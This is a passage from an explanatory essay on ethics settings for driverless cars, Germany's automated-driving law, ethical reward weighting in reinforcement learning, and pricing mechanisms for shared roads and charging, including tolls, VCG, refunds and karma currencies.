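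### Objections to minimising harm

Hübner and White accept that users' self-interest is legitimate, but they argue that harm minimisation ignores the difference between people involved in a crash and people who are not. In their view, a car shouldn't drive into a roadside café to save a larger number of people on the road. They compare harm minimisation to John Harris's *survival lottery*, a thought experiment in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person and use the organs to save two or more patients. The scheme would raise everyone's chance of survival, yet almost nobody would accept it.

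Gogoll and Müller left open who counts as affected. Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's method gives no principled reason to exclude bystanders, because anyone could turn out to be one. They would keep harm minimisation among people already involved and add a constraint that protects everyone else. This would change the content of the common setting, but the setting could still apply to every car.

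In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He would build cars with no rule for choosing one human life over another. He argues that a mandate takes moral decisions away from individuals when those decisions matter most, and that it uses the people it sacrifices merely as means to save others. He adds the utilitarian objection that people will live with fear, which is also a harm, if they know that a car may kill them because they happened to cross the wrong street at the wrong moment.

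Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives than no setting. He supposes that cars without ethics settings prevent 80% of traffic deaths and that settings could prevent the rest. Even then, he thinks the moral damage would outweigh the extra lives saved. This is hard to accept for the full 20%. Traffic already kills people who were in the wrong place at the wrong moment, without causing general terror, and Bracanović says that his point about fear is conceptual and not a finding about how people would react.

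A car without an ethics setting may also be impossible to build. Krügel argues that automated cars distribute risk between road users in ordinary traffic too, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the question. When a car overtakes a cyclist, it must choose how close to pass the cyclist and how close to pass the oncoming lorry, and that choice shifts risk from one person to another. If one manufacturer could still sell a car that favours its occupants, buyers would have a reason to want it. Bracanović's proposal would therefore have to bind everyone, which would make it a minimal mandatory setting.

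Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees with Gogoll and Müller that leaving these choices to individuals is a problem, but disagrees about the rule and about what thought experiments can show. Gogoll and Müller treat a thought experiment as a scientific model, useful only if it includes every morally important variable of the real problem. The standard trolley case, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, fails that test. Lawlor replies that such cases work like laboratory experiments. A philosopher compares two cases that differ in one respect and asks what explains the different verdicts.

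In Lawlor's example, five pedestrians have run into a car's path, one has already crossed to the other lane, and one has stayed on the pavement. If a trolley could be diverted onto either of two side tracks, each with one person on it, someone willing to divert it would have no reason to prefer one track. Yet driving onto the pavement seems clearly worse than swerving into the other lane, although one person would die either way. Lawlor concludes that places where people are entitled to be, such as pavements and crossings, should count as safe spaces that a car may not endanger, even to save more lives. He also counts the other lane in this example and the inside of the car as safe spaces.

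Lawlor's distinction between models and trolley cases helps to judge Gogoll and Müller's argument. Their table of risks is a model, so leaving out guilt or visible settings would count against it, even though a trolley case can look nothing like a road and be no worse for it.

Lawlor's rule can greatly increase the expected number of deaths. In one of his cases, a truck blocks the path of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, each passenger has a 36% chance of dying, which makes 1.8 expected deaths. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying, which makes 0.01. Lawlor still says that the car should stay in its lane. He compares swerving to a doctor who imposes a 1% risk of death on a healthy patient, without consent, to save five others. Most people would probably want the car to swerve, as Lawlor himself suspects, and it is difficult to see how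 the pedestrian could justify to the passengers a choice with 180 times as many expected deaths.

His better reply to the claim that self-interest favours harm minimisation is that people partly control which position they will be in. A careful pedestrian who keeps to the pavement may be safer if cars never swerve than if they swerve towards her to avoid a group of reckless strangers. A rule against swerving also gives people a reason to be careful, so it might reduce deaths overall, although nobody has shown that it would.

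*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in the UK and Japan, suggests a practical problem with a single mandatory setting. Requiring driverless cars to save the most lives could put people off buying them, and so save fewer lives.

The objections about sacrificing people are much weaker for traffic jams and power peaks, because sending a car down a slower road kills nobody. Disagreement about what to minimise matters more. A rule that minimises total delay counts a nurse's minute the same as a shopper's, and it sends a car past a school even if the car's owner objects. A rule for home controllers has to weigh a cold flat against a half-charged car. Gogoll and Müller assume that everyone wants to avoid the same harm, which is reasonable when the harm is death but much less so for nearly everything else at stake on a road or a grid.

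### What German law settled

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister published rules for automated driving. It prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age or gender. It also prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. But it said general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, as long as those who create the risks of traffic don't sacrifice people who are not involved.

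These statements support different conclusions, and the commission's members openly disagreed. Their report considers the argument that, before anyone knows who the victims will be, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later harms, but does not conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save others. It suggests, though, that reducing the number of victims might be permissible if several people are already in danger.

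Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect in July 2021, adopted only part of this. Cars with an autonomous driving function need a system that

- avoids and reduces harm,
- gives human life the highest priority when different legal interests conflict, and
- does not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

The act neither forbids offsetting lives nor requires cars to save the greater number. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, a commentary on the law, points out that the act doesn't define personal characteristics. A developer can't tell from the act whether a car may treat a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules differently from one who obeys them.

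A German decree of 2022 went further. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not give those people less protection than the occupants. Some call this the Mercedes rule, because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. German law thus bans the selfish setting without saying exactly what must replace it. This achieves much of what Gogoll and Müller wanted, because their prisoner's dilemma arises only if users or manufacturers can choose that setting.

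Robotaxis come close to having a common ethics setting. A Waymo passenger chooses the destination, but the company decides how every car in its fleet weighs her safety against a cyclist's, within traffic law and the conditions of its permits. Passengers therefore can't choose more selfish settings than one another, but competing companies still could, if riders preferred the fleet that protected them most.

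### Training a common ethic into many agents

A legislator can write "minimise harm", but a car or home controller needs that rule in a form it can learn from. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), researchers often represent ethics as an additional reward, alongside rewards for goals such as profit or efficiency. Whoever sets the weights on these rewards determines how the agent trades ethics against its other goals.

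Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar developed a method for choosing the weight, called *ethical embedding*. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes how it works. The designer starts with an individual reward and an ethical reward and combines them into one number:

total reward = individual reward + w · ethical reward

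The weight *w* must be large enough that every policy with the highest total reward also has the highest possible ethical reward. (A *policy* is a complete plan for what to do in each situation.) The designer otherwise interferes with the agent's learning as little as possible. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent, because the ethical policy now also earns the highest total reward.

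Suppose a home controller can charge the car fully during the neighbourhood's evening peak, do half the charging then, or wait until the peak is over. The rewards below are invented.

| Policy | Individual reward | Ethical reward | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge during the peak | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Charge half during the peak | 9 | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Wait | 7 | 4 | 11 | 19 |

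With a weight of 1, the controller learns to charge half, which is better than ignoring the neighbours but not the most ethical policy. Waiting earns the highest reward only when the weight is above 2. It needs a higher weight to outscore charging half than to outscore ignoring the neighbours, so a designer who compared only the two extremes would set the weight too low.

With many agents, each one's reward also depends on what the others do. The multi-agent version of the method therefore searches for a weight that produces an *ethical equilibrium*, in which all agents follow the ethical policy. In the crash example, switching to the selfish setting gains a car 1 and adds 2 to other people's risk, so a penalty above 1/2 for each unit of risk imposed on others gives harm minimisation the higher reward whatever the other cars do. Other games can have several equilibria, and agents that learn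 by trial and error may settle in a worse one even though the ethical one exists.

The method gives the agents a reason to behave ethically but doesn't change what their owners want. A household that can install different software still gains by charging during the peak, so the operator has to check what software the controllers run. The mathematics also doesn't determine what the ethical reward should be. Chaput and colleagues kept four moral values separate so that each user could choose between them when they conflicted. Under a common setting, someone has to make that choice once for everyone, and if the ethical reward contains a mistake, a weight that guarantees the agents follow the reward will make them all act on the mistake.

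### Two moral types of car

If every automated car follows the same rule, other road users can exploit it. For example, if all automated cars stop whenever a pedestrian steps into the road, pedestrians soon learn that they can cross anywhere, and traffic slows to a crawl. Yoo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*, takes this problem from Millard-Ball's work and proposes two types of car instead of one. One type gives priority to people outside the car, including cyclists and motorcyclists, and the other to the people inside. Yoo thinks this also suits the public better, since surveys find that many people want other people's cars to spare pedestrians but their own to protect its passengers.

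In Yoo's game, a pedestrian is about to cross illegally in front of an automated car, and each either goes or stops. The pedestrian's best outcome is to cross while the car stops, her second best is to wait, and her worst is a collision. The outsider-first car's best outcome is to drive on while the pedestrian waits, but it ranks stopping above a collision, so it stops if it expects her to cross. The insider-first car drives on whatever she does.

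The game is *Bayesian*, which means that a player lacks some information and acts on probabilities. Here the pedestrian doesn't know which type of car is coming. Yoo's conditions fix the order of the payoffs, and invented numbers show how they work. Say that crossing safely is worth 1 to her, waiting 0 and a collision −9. If a share p of the cars puts insiders first and all the others would stop, crossing is worth

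(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

The pedestrian's expected payoff from crossing is negative once more than a tenth of the cars put their occupants first. She can't tell the two types of car apart, so she waits for both, and a small minority of occupant-first cars keeps traffic moving for all of them.

The model explains why a uniformly cautious fleet encourages pedestrians to cross carelessly, but its remedy is hard to defend. The insider-first car deters the pedestrian only because its payoff is higher for hitting her than for stopping, even when stopping would endanger nobody inside. Such a car seems unlikely to comply with the German decree. Yoo also argues that the two types treat people evenly, since car occupants made up about 44% of road deaths in the European Union in 2019 and pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists about 45%. But the pedestrian is the one in danger in this encounter,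 and those totals don't reflect how risk is divided in a particular encounter.

A fine could replace the risk of a collision as the deterrent. With the same numbers, the pedestrian would also wait if the expected fine lowered her payoff by more than 1, and every car could still stop for anyone who crossed anyway.

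## The view that users should pay for the costs they impose on others

A fine for stepping in front of a car puts a price on one kind of behaviour. Many economists would extend this idea to almost everything people do on shared infrastructure. The operator would calculate the cost each choice imposes on others (its externality) and charge the user for it, without trying to change anyone's ethics. A selfish driver, for example, would pay for the delay she causes others.

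Charging users for the costs they impose on others suits people who disagree about ethics, because the operator no longer has to decide which of them is right. A driver who refuses to pass the school can take the long way round and pay for any delay she causes there. The operator must still make moral decisions about which effects on other people count as costs and how much money each is worth.

### A toll equal to the delay

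If x drivers use a road and each spends l(x) on it, their total travel time is x · l(x). A little extra traffic raises this total at the rate

l(x) + x · l′(x)

An extra driver already bears the first term, her own travel time. The *marginal-cost toll* charges her for the second, her externality. Her cost then equals the whole effect of her trip on the total, so even a purely selfish driver picks the road where that effect is smallest.

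On Pigou's fast road, the toll is worth x hours. A driver compares 2x there with 1 on the slow road, so traffic settles at x = 0.5, the optimal split. A fully altruistic driver makes the same comparison without a toll. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* describes marginal-cost pricing as a way to induce artificial altruism.

However, nobody in the town is better off yet. Drivers on the fast road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while drivers on the slow road spend an hour. Everyone still bears the equivalent of an hour, and the operator collects the whole gain as revenue. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a general result by Cole and colleagues that, if toll payments count as a cost to users, marginal-cost tolls do not improve the equilibrium on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.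 The benefit to users therefore depends on what the operator does with the revenue. If it returns the money in equal shares, every commuter in Pigou's town bears the equivalent of 45 minutes instead of an hour.

The operator must also know how much drivers value their time. According to *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), marginal-cost tolls guarantee the best routing on every network if all users respond to tolls in the same known way, but the guarantee weakens when the operator doesn't know how sensitive users are to tolls. Suppose the operator assumes that everyone values an hour at £10 and charges £5 for the fast road. If four fifths of the drivers actually value an hour at £40 and the rest at £5, only the first group takes the fast road. The average travel time is then 0.84 hours instead of 0.75. On some networks, a toll that part of the population ignores makes traffic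 considerably worse than no toll.

Altruism also changes the right toll. If every driver pays the toll and also cares about delaying others, each counts the same delay twice and too few take the fast road, as with the ethical knob's altruistic mode. The right toll for a driver with altruism level *a* is only (1 − a) · x · l′(x), but a discount for altruists would again tempt selfish drivers to pose as altruists.

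### Whether paying replaces caring

People may also stop caring about the costs they impose on others once they have paid for them. In the best-known study of this effect, published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of a service and no longer felt they were imposing on the staff.

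If paying a toll makes altruistic drivers selfish, the effect on travel time depends on the size of the toll. With a quarter of the drivers fully altruistic and no toll, the average travel time on Pigou's roads is 0.8125 hours. If the operator introduces a toll worth six minutes and the altruists become selfish, drivers fill the fast road until it carries 90% of them, and the average rises to 0.91 hours. In this example, any toll worth less than a quarter of an hour increases the average travel time. The full marginal-cost toll still produces the optimal split because it doesn't depend on altruism.

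A defender of tolls can therefore reply that crowding out is an argument against setting tolls too low. That is right for the costs the toll covers, but a driver who comes to see the road as something she pays for may also become less considerate in ways that carry no charge, such as being less willing to let another car merge.

### Why the truth is the best report

A traffic counter can tell the operator how many cars are on a road. With charging slots, the harm that one user does by taking a slot depends on how much the others wanted it, and only they know that. The standard answer is the *VCG mechanism*, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It works as follows:

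1. Each user reports how much money each possible outcome is worth to them.
2. The operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value.
3. Each user pays the difference between the highest total the others could have had without that user and the total they get now.

Suppose three car owners want two charging slots. A slot is worth £9 to A, £6 to B and £4 to C, so A and B win. Without A, the slots would go to B and C, who would get £10 of value between them. With A there, they get only B's £6, so A pays the £4 difference. Without B, A and C would get £13 instead of £9, so B also pays £4. C pays nothing.

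No user can gain by lying. A user's gain is their value for the outcome minus their payment:

gain = own value − (best total for the others without this user − others' total now)

Rearranged, this is

gain = (own value + others' total now) − best total for the others without this user

The last term doesn't depend on what the user reports. The operator maximises the sum in brackets if the user tells the truth, so a lie can't increase it, whatever the others report. If C exaggerates and reports 7, she wins a slot worth £4 to her and pays £6 for it. If B reports 5, he still pays £4, and if he reports 3, he loses a slot that would have left him £2 ahead.

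The proof's most important assumption is that everything a user cares about has a value in money, and that a user's wellbeing is this value minus what they pay. Economists call such preferences *quasi-linear*. Someone who refuses to drive past the school can express this by reporting a very low value for that route, but a person who thinks it wrong to sell places in a queue has no honest number to report. The proof also assumes that the operator finds the best outcome, and that users act alone and report directly. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in the second-price auction, the simplest case of VCG, users who bid through learning agents may gain by misreporting to those agents.

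The guarantee of honesty also assumes, less obviously, that users are selfish about money and don't care what other people pay. It can fail when users are kind. For example, C loses if she reports honestly, so if she is fond of A and B, she can report 0 instead, which costs her nothing and saves each of them £4.

### Preferences about other people

VCG can handle moral preferences about others if users are allowed to report how much they value what happens to other people. For example, C might also place a value of £3 on B being served, or might instead place a value of −£6 on A being served.

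| | C cares only about her own slot | C values B's being served at 3 | C objects to A's being served at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value if A and B charge | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Total value if A and C charge | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Total value if B and C charge | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Payments | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 1 | B 3, C 9 |

When C wishes B well, B's bill falls from £4 to £1, because C now gets £3 of pleasure from B having the slot that C would otherwise have had. When C objects to A, the operator serves B and C, even though A values a slot more than anyone else does. C pays the operator £9, the full value of what A lost, and A receives none of it.

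The mechanism has worked as designed, since the outcome has the highest total value and C has paid for the harm. But whether the outcome is acceptable depends on why C objects, and the mechanism counts her objection as 6 whatever the reason. She might object because A charges at an hour when the grid has to start a gas plant, because A has had a slot every night this week, or because she dislikes A's religion.

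The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called wishes about what other people should get *external preferences*. He argued that counting these preferences denies people equal treatment, because what a person receives then depends on how much others like or approve of them. In the example, A's £9 counts for only £3 once the operator subtracts C's objection.

An operator could therefore ignore external preferences and address the reasonable concerns behind them in other ways. It can charge everyone for pollution, and it can adopt a rule about taking turns and defend it in public. The objection to A's religion would then rightly have no influence. C's goodwill towards B would not count either, but she could still express it by paying part of B's bill.

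Even the friendly preferences are open to abuse, which is a practical reason to ignore them. C's claim to value B's charging at 3 costs her nothing and saves B £3. If she claimed 10, the formula would make the operator pay B £6, and C would still pay nothing. Two friends could take turns inflating their claims for each other and drain the operator's account. The operator could refuse to make such payments, but then users would no longer pay exactly the harm they cause, and the proof that reporting truthfully is best for each user would not apply.

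### Electric cars and household demand

Recent designs mostly count only what users want for themselves. *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (El Amrani, Horel and colleagues, 2025) applies VCG to a charging station that can't charge all its cars at full power at once. Each driver reports when she wants to leave, how much charge she wants and how much she would mind a delay or a shortfall. The cost of a delay rises with its square, so waiting two hours is four times as bad as waiting one. The station picks the schedule with the lowest total cost, and each driver pays for her electricity plus any increase she causes in the other drivers' costs.

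One study simulated five Nissan Leafs at a charging station limited to 10 kW, less than a third of what the cars could draw together. When drivers did not have to pay for the costs they imposed on others, a driver gained by claiming to be less flexible than she was. With these payments, drivers who asked to leave early or claimed to be inflexible tended to pay more.

The simulations also show that honest reports are much more useful when drivers' preferences differ widely. In Swiss survey data, drivers wanted an average of $31 in compensation for an hour's delay, and most answers were close together. Knowing each driver's exact figure instead of only the average cut total costs by just 0.15%. In a modified population that mixed very inflexible drivers with completely flexible ones, it cut them by 34%. A complicated mechanism for learning people's preferences is therefore a waste of effort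 where they mostly want the same thing, but it may be very useful where they differ as much as altruists and egoists do.

Finding the best schedule takes too long for larger stations, so El Amrani and colleagues use an approximate method whose schedules cost on average 2.4% more than the minimum. The proof that drivers gain nothing by lying holds only for the true minimum, so a driver might gain from a lie that happened to lead the method to a better schedule, though she would have trouble working out which lie to tell.

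All this assumes that people can state their costs. Few could say what it is worth to them to keep a bedroom heated for another hour. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask households to compare options instead. Their setting is *demand response*, in which a grid operator pays households to change their energy use when supply is tight. Each question offers two such changes, and the household says which it prefers. The model allows for human inconsistency by making the answer partly random:

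probability of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

where u(a) and u(b) are the household's utilities from the two options. If the options are equally good, the probability is 1/2, and it approaches 1 as *a* gets better. The operator chooses the most informative comparisons, estimates each household's costs from the answers and applies VCG to the estimates.

Because the estimates contain errors, a household may still gain slightly by lying. Landolt and colleagues prove that the most it can gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, so halving that gain takes four times as many questions. In simulations with 1,000 questions per household, the largest gain from overstating costs was $0.03 under VCG and $0.22 under a simpler rule that paid each household its own estimated cost.

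A thousand questions is far too many for a person; the home controller of Chaput and colleagues asked its user 42. A home controller that already knew its owner's preferences could answer them, but the operator would have to trust it to answer truthfully. Researchers have proposed related auctions for people whose preferences help train language models, where asking many questions is normal.

Another approach is to offer a menu. In *CONSENT* (Sen, Talusan and colleagues, 2026), a driver who plugs in her car at an office building says when she will leave and how much charge she needs. She can have exactly that, or accept less charge and a later departure at a different price. One option allows up to 6.25 percentage points less charge and a departure up to 30 minutes later, and the most demanding allows up to 20 points and 105 minutes. She can also reject every option and charge elsewhere.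 Her price is the cost of her electricity minus a share of what the building expects to save because she is there.

Sen and colleagues calibrated the menu with a survey of 28 people at a university and simulated it with data from a commercial site in California. Drivers paid 13.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 22% below the utility's peak rate. They rejected the offers 22% of the time, compared with 35% for an earlier type of menu. The building's monthly cost was $8,480, about 3.5% less than with smart scheduling and free electricity for drivers.

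The building's bill fell by $305 a month, but most of that saving seems to have come from the drivers, who paid $254. With the same scheduling and a fixed price, the building would have paid $8,457, slightly less than with negotiation. The menu's main benefit is therefore a lower price for drivers, at almost no cost to the building.

Sen and colleagues call the framework strategyproof, but their proof covers only drivers who claim that they will leave earlier than planned or that they need more charge than they do. Either claim gives the building fewer possible schedules, so it can't lower the building's cost or increase the driver's discount. The proof does not cover a driver who promises to stay until seven, takes the discount and leaves at five, or people who overstate their inconvenience in the survey that sets the menu. It also applies only to a single negotiation. Sen and colleagues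 leave repeated negotiations to future work, although the same people park at an office every workday.

### Budgets that don't balance

VCG payments equal the harm that each user causes others, so they don't necessarily add up to what the operator needs. In an example constructed by El Amrani and colleagues, a charging station pays $104 to the owner of a fully charged car because the other cars can draw on its battery. The mechanism doesn't guarantee the station a profit, though theirs made one on average.

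Reservations make the operator more likely to lose money. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (Su, Ju and colleagues, 2025), drivers can book a slot the day before and exchange it once they know their plans. Suppose a driver paid 2 to book the only slot. On the day, the slot is worth 7 to her and 10 to a second driver, so it should go to him. Under VCG, he pays 7, the value she gives up, and she receives 10, the value he gets from her slot. The operator takes in 9, including her original 2, and pays out 10.

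No formula can fix this in general. Su and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no mechanism can at once ensure honest reporting, choose the most valuable allocation, guarantee that nobody loses by having reserved, and avoid running at a loss. Their mechanism gives up the most valuable allocation. Drivers come one at a time, and each either keeps her booking or cancels it for a full refund and buys another slot at a posted price. Nobody gains by lying and the operator never pays anyone, but in the example the first driver would keep her slot and the newcomer, who values it more, would go without. Two drivers who each wanted the other's slot might also be unable to swap.

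In some electricity settings, VCG brings in no money. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) considers consumers who pool the charges for using more or less electricity than scheduled. Pooling helps because one household's excess can offset another's shortfall. Under VCG, most consumers pay nothing and the rest receive money, so the pool's operator runs a deficit.

The opposite problem is a surplus. In the example with A, B and C, the operator collects £8 for slots that may have cost it nothing. Returning the money in equal shares would give C, who loses anyway, a reason to report £5.90 instead of £4, because that would raise what A and B pay and increase her share from £2.67 to £3.93. This hardly matters on a road with thousands of drivers, because no single driver has much effect on the toll revenue, but a neighbourhood with three car owners needs a better way to return the money.

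The Bailey–Cavallo scheme refunds each user an equal share of the revenue that the operator would have collected without them, so each refund depends only on what the others report. Suppose a fourth owner, D, values a slot at £2. A and B still pay £4 each. Without any one of A, B or C, the revenue would have been £4, so each of them gets back £1. Without D, it would have been £8, so D gets £2. The operator returns £5 of its £8, and nobody can increase their own refund by lying.

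*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) shows how an operator could return all the money it collects. Suppose three people bid 9, 6 and 1 for one item. Normally the highest bidder wins and pays 6. Odahara's operator instead announces two payment rules before the bidding, and an outside event that nobody can influence later decides which one applies. Under one rule, the highest bidder pays 6 and the other two receive 3 each. Under the other, nobody pays anything. Payments sum to zero under both rules. Each bidder's worst possible payment is the one they would make in the ordinary auction, so bidders who judge by the worst case have the same reason to be honest.

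People who don't judge by the worst case have a reason to lie. The second bidder could bid 8 and receive 4 instead of 3 if the first rule applied, and would lose nothing if the second rule applied. Odahara acknowledges such ties, and also proves that the repair is impossible if everyone knows exactly how often each rule applies, unless the original payments already balanced. The repair is therefore poorly suited to a neighbourhood charger, whose users would soon learn the frequencies. Bailey–Cavallo refunds return less but don't depend on how people think about uncertainty.

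### Users who act together

VCG protects the operator against a user who lies alone, but not against users who agree to lie together. A and B pay £4 each only because C wants a slot. If they give C £2 to report 0, they pay the operator nothing and all three are better off. Neighbours who share a charger, or home controllers from the same company, could easily arrange this.

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) analyses a version of VCG in which honesty is each participant's best strategy and each participant is guaranteed a certain expected benefit. The benefit is guaranteed only if other people's reports don't depend on that participant's private information, a condition that can fail when people coordinate. The paper's alternative mechanism offers the same guarantees and also balances its budget.

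Collusion is less of a risk for an operator with many anonymous users, because large groups find it hard to agree on a plan and even harder to enforce it. This is another reason why tolls suit a motorway better than VCG suits a small car park.

### Ability to pay and need

The most serious objection is that willingness to pay is a poor measure of need. Suppose C is a nurse on call. She needs a charged car so much that she would offer £12 if she could, but she has only £4 to spend. If she reports £12, she wins a slot at a price of £6, which she can't pay. So she reports £4, and the slots go to two people who need them less. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) traces this concern to the economist Martin Weitzman and gives cancer treatment as an example of something that people may need far more than their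 willingness to pay suggests.

Jalota and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any road toll increases wealth inequality among people who travel between the same two places. They propose refunding the revenue. Everyone pays the same toll for a given road, and people with the same income, value of time and journey receive the same fixed refund. The refund doesn't depend on which road a person takes, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to avoid the busy one.

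Suppose half the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at £30 and the other half, who are poorer, value it at £10. Without a toll, everyone takes the fast road and loses an hour. With a toll of £15, the richer drivers take the fast road and the poorer ones take the slow road. A richer driver pays £15 to save half an hour, which is worth £15 to them, and a poorer driver still loses an hour, so neither has gained. But the toll raises £7.50 per commuter. If the operator returns this money equally, everybody is £7.50 better off than before the toll. The operator could reduce inequality further by giving the poorer drivers more.

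Jalota and colleagues prove that, on general road networks, some toll-and-refund schemes make every group better off than having no toll, lower the total cost of travel and don't increase inequality. The best of these schemes achieve both the lowest total cost and the lowest inequality. They still do so when groups of drivers can change routes to change their refunds.

The proof assumes that the operator knows every group's income and value of time. If the operator had to ask, people would have a reason to give whatever answers got them the largest refund. Refunds based on income are more practical than refunds based on people's stated value of time, because income is easier to check and tax authorities already check it.

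New York has tested a simpler toll since January 2025. Most drivers pay $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan during the day. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) compared traffic there with trends in other large American cities and found that speeds in the zone rose by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers returned when they noticed that the roads were clearer. Trips that never entered the zone also became 0.4 to 1.9% faster. There are so many of these trips that they account for most of the benefit to drivers.

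Cook and colleagues also found that faster trips were spread across richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This weakens the fear that only the wealthy would gain, but it doesn't show that drivers who pay the $9 toll or give up their trip because of it are compensated, and New York doesn't send them refunds. The toll raised more than $550 million in its first year, according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel, cleaner air* (2026), and the money funds public transport, including new buses, signals and station lifts. This spending helps many people who are too poor to drive, but does little for night-shift workers who have no train home.

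New York's plan also includes a 50% discount for low-income vehicle owners and a tax credit for low-income residents of the zone, METRO Magazine reports. A discount makes the toll fairer but weakens it, because a driver who pays half price delays other people as much as one who pays in full. A fixed payment of the same value would help her equally and keep her full incentive to avoid the busy hours.

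Refunds answer only part of the objection. The calculation that sends richer drivers down the fast road counts an hour of their time as three times as valuable as an hour of a poorer driver's. A refund can make the poorer driver better off than before the toll, but she still takes the slow road every morning. People who find that unfair even with the refund want to stop drivers from buying priority with money, for example by giving everyone an equal amount of a separate currency such as karma.

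## The view that priority should be bought with a currency separate from money

Karma is a currency that users gain by letting others go first and spend when they want to go first themselves. Nobody can buy it, so a rich driver starts with no more of it than a poor one. Its supporters think urgency, not wealth, should decide who gets the fast road on a given morning. They also point out that most people use the same roads and grid for years. A driver who is in no hurry on Monday may have a flight to catch on Thursday, so she has a reason to let others go first on Monday and save the karma for Thursday.

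If priority is allocated only once, a rule such as "most urgent first" just encourages drivers to exaggerate. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland about one-off choices between three or more outcomes without money. If a rule is strategyproof and never picks an outcome when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws a user by lot and gives her what she likes best. For a fast lane, that means a lottery. The theorem doesn't apply to VCG, which uses money, or to karma, where users give up later priority to get priority today. Posing as an altruist doesn't help a selfish driver, because users gain karma only by yielding.

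### Two drivers at a crossing

Suppose Ana and Ben reach the same narrow crossing on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each time, one of them has to wait, and the driver who waits loses an amount equal to their urgency. Ana's urgency is 5 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, while Ben's is 1 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday.

If Ana and Ben toss a coin to decide who goes first, the expected cost is 3 each day and 6 over both days. Taking turns also averages 6, because the total is 2 if Ana goes first on Monday and 10 if Ben does. In a karma scheme, each driver starts with 4 karma, and the higher bidder goes first and pays the bid to the other.

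| | Urgency (Ana, Ben) | Bids (Ana, Ben) | Who waits | Cost | Karma afterwards (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, 1 | 3, 1 | Ben | 1 | 1, 7 |
| Tuesday | 1, 5 | 1, 3 | Ana | 1 | 4, 4 |

The total cost is 2, the lowest possible, and both drivers end with the karma they started with. Ben could exaggerate his urgency on Monday by bidding all 4. He would save 1 that day, but on Tuesday he would have nothing to bid and would wait at a cost of 5.

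Saving is less attractive when urgency varies less. In a two-day example from Elokda and colleagues, each driver has one token for a priority lane with room for half of them, and each driver's urgency is high or low with equal probability on each day. Suppose everyone else saves their token for the second day. A driver with low urgency can use hers now and be sure of a place, or keep it for a half chance of a place tomorrow, when her expected urgency is midway between high and low. Keeping it is better if

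(high + low) / 4 > low

which means that high urgency must be more than three times low urgency. With 5 and 1, keeping the token is worth 1.5 and using it is worth 1. Above that ratio, spending the token on the first day only if one's urgency is high is the best strategy whatever the others do. Below it, this is still an equilibrium, but drivers must rely on one another to follow it.

### From two drivers to a whole town

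Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, describe a scheme for large populations. With a fast lane as the resource, it works like this:

1. The operator gives every user the same amount of karma.
2. Each user who wants the lane makes a sealed bid, up to their whole balance.
3. The highest bidders get in until the lane is full. A random draw settles ties.
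4. The winners pay, either directly to users who yielded or into a common pot.
5. The operator shares out the pot, usually equally.

The total amount of karma never changes. If 20 of 100 drivers enter the lane at 5 karma each, the 100 karma collected is split equally, so every driver gets 1. Each driver who entered is then down 4, and everyone else is up 1. The scheme can run indefinitely, and a driver who wastes her karma recovers by yielding for a while.

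It is less obvious how much to bid. Karma is useless outside the scheme, so its value depends on what other people bid, which depends on what they think it is worth. Elokda and colleagues model this as a *dynamic population game*, in which each user faces random opponents from a large population. A user's position consists of their current urgency and their karma balance. For each possible bid, they consider

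value of the bid = −(urgency × chance of losing) + α × (expected value of their next position)

where α, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much they care about the future.

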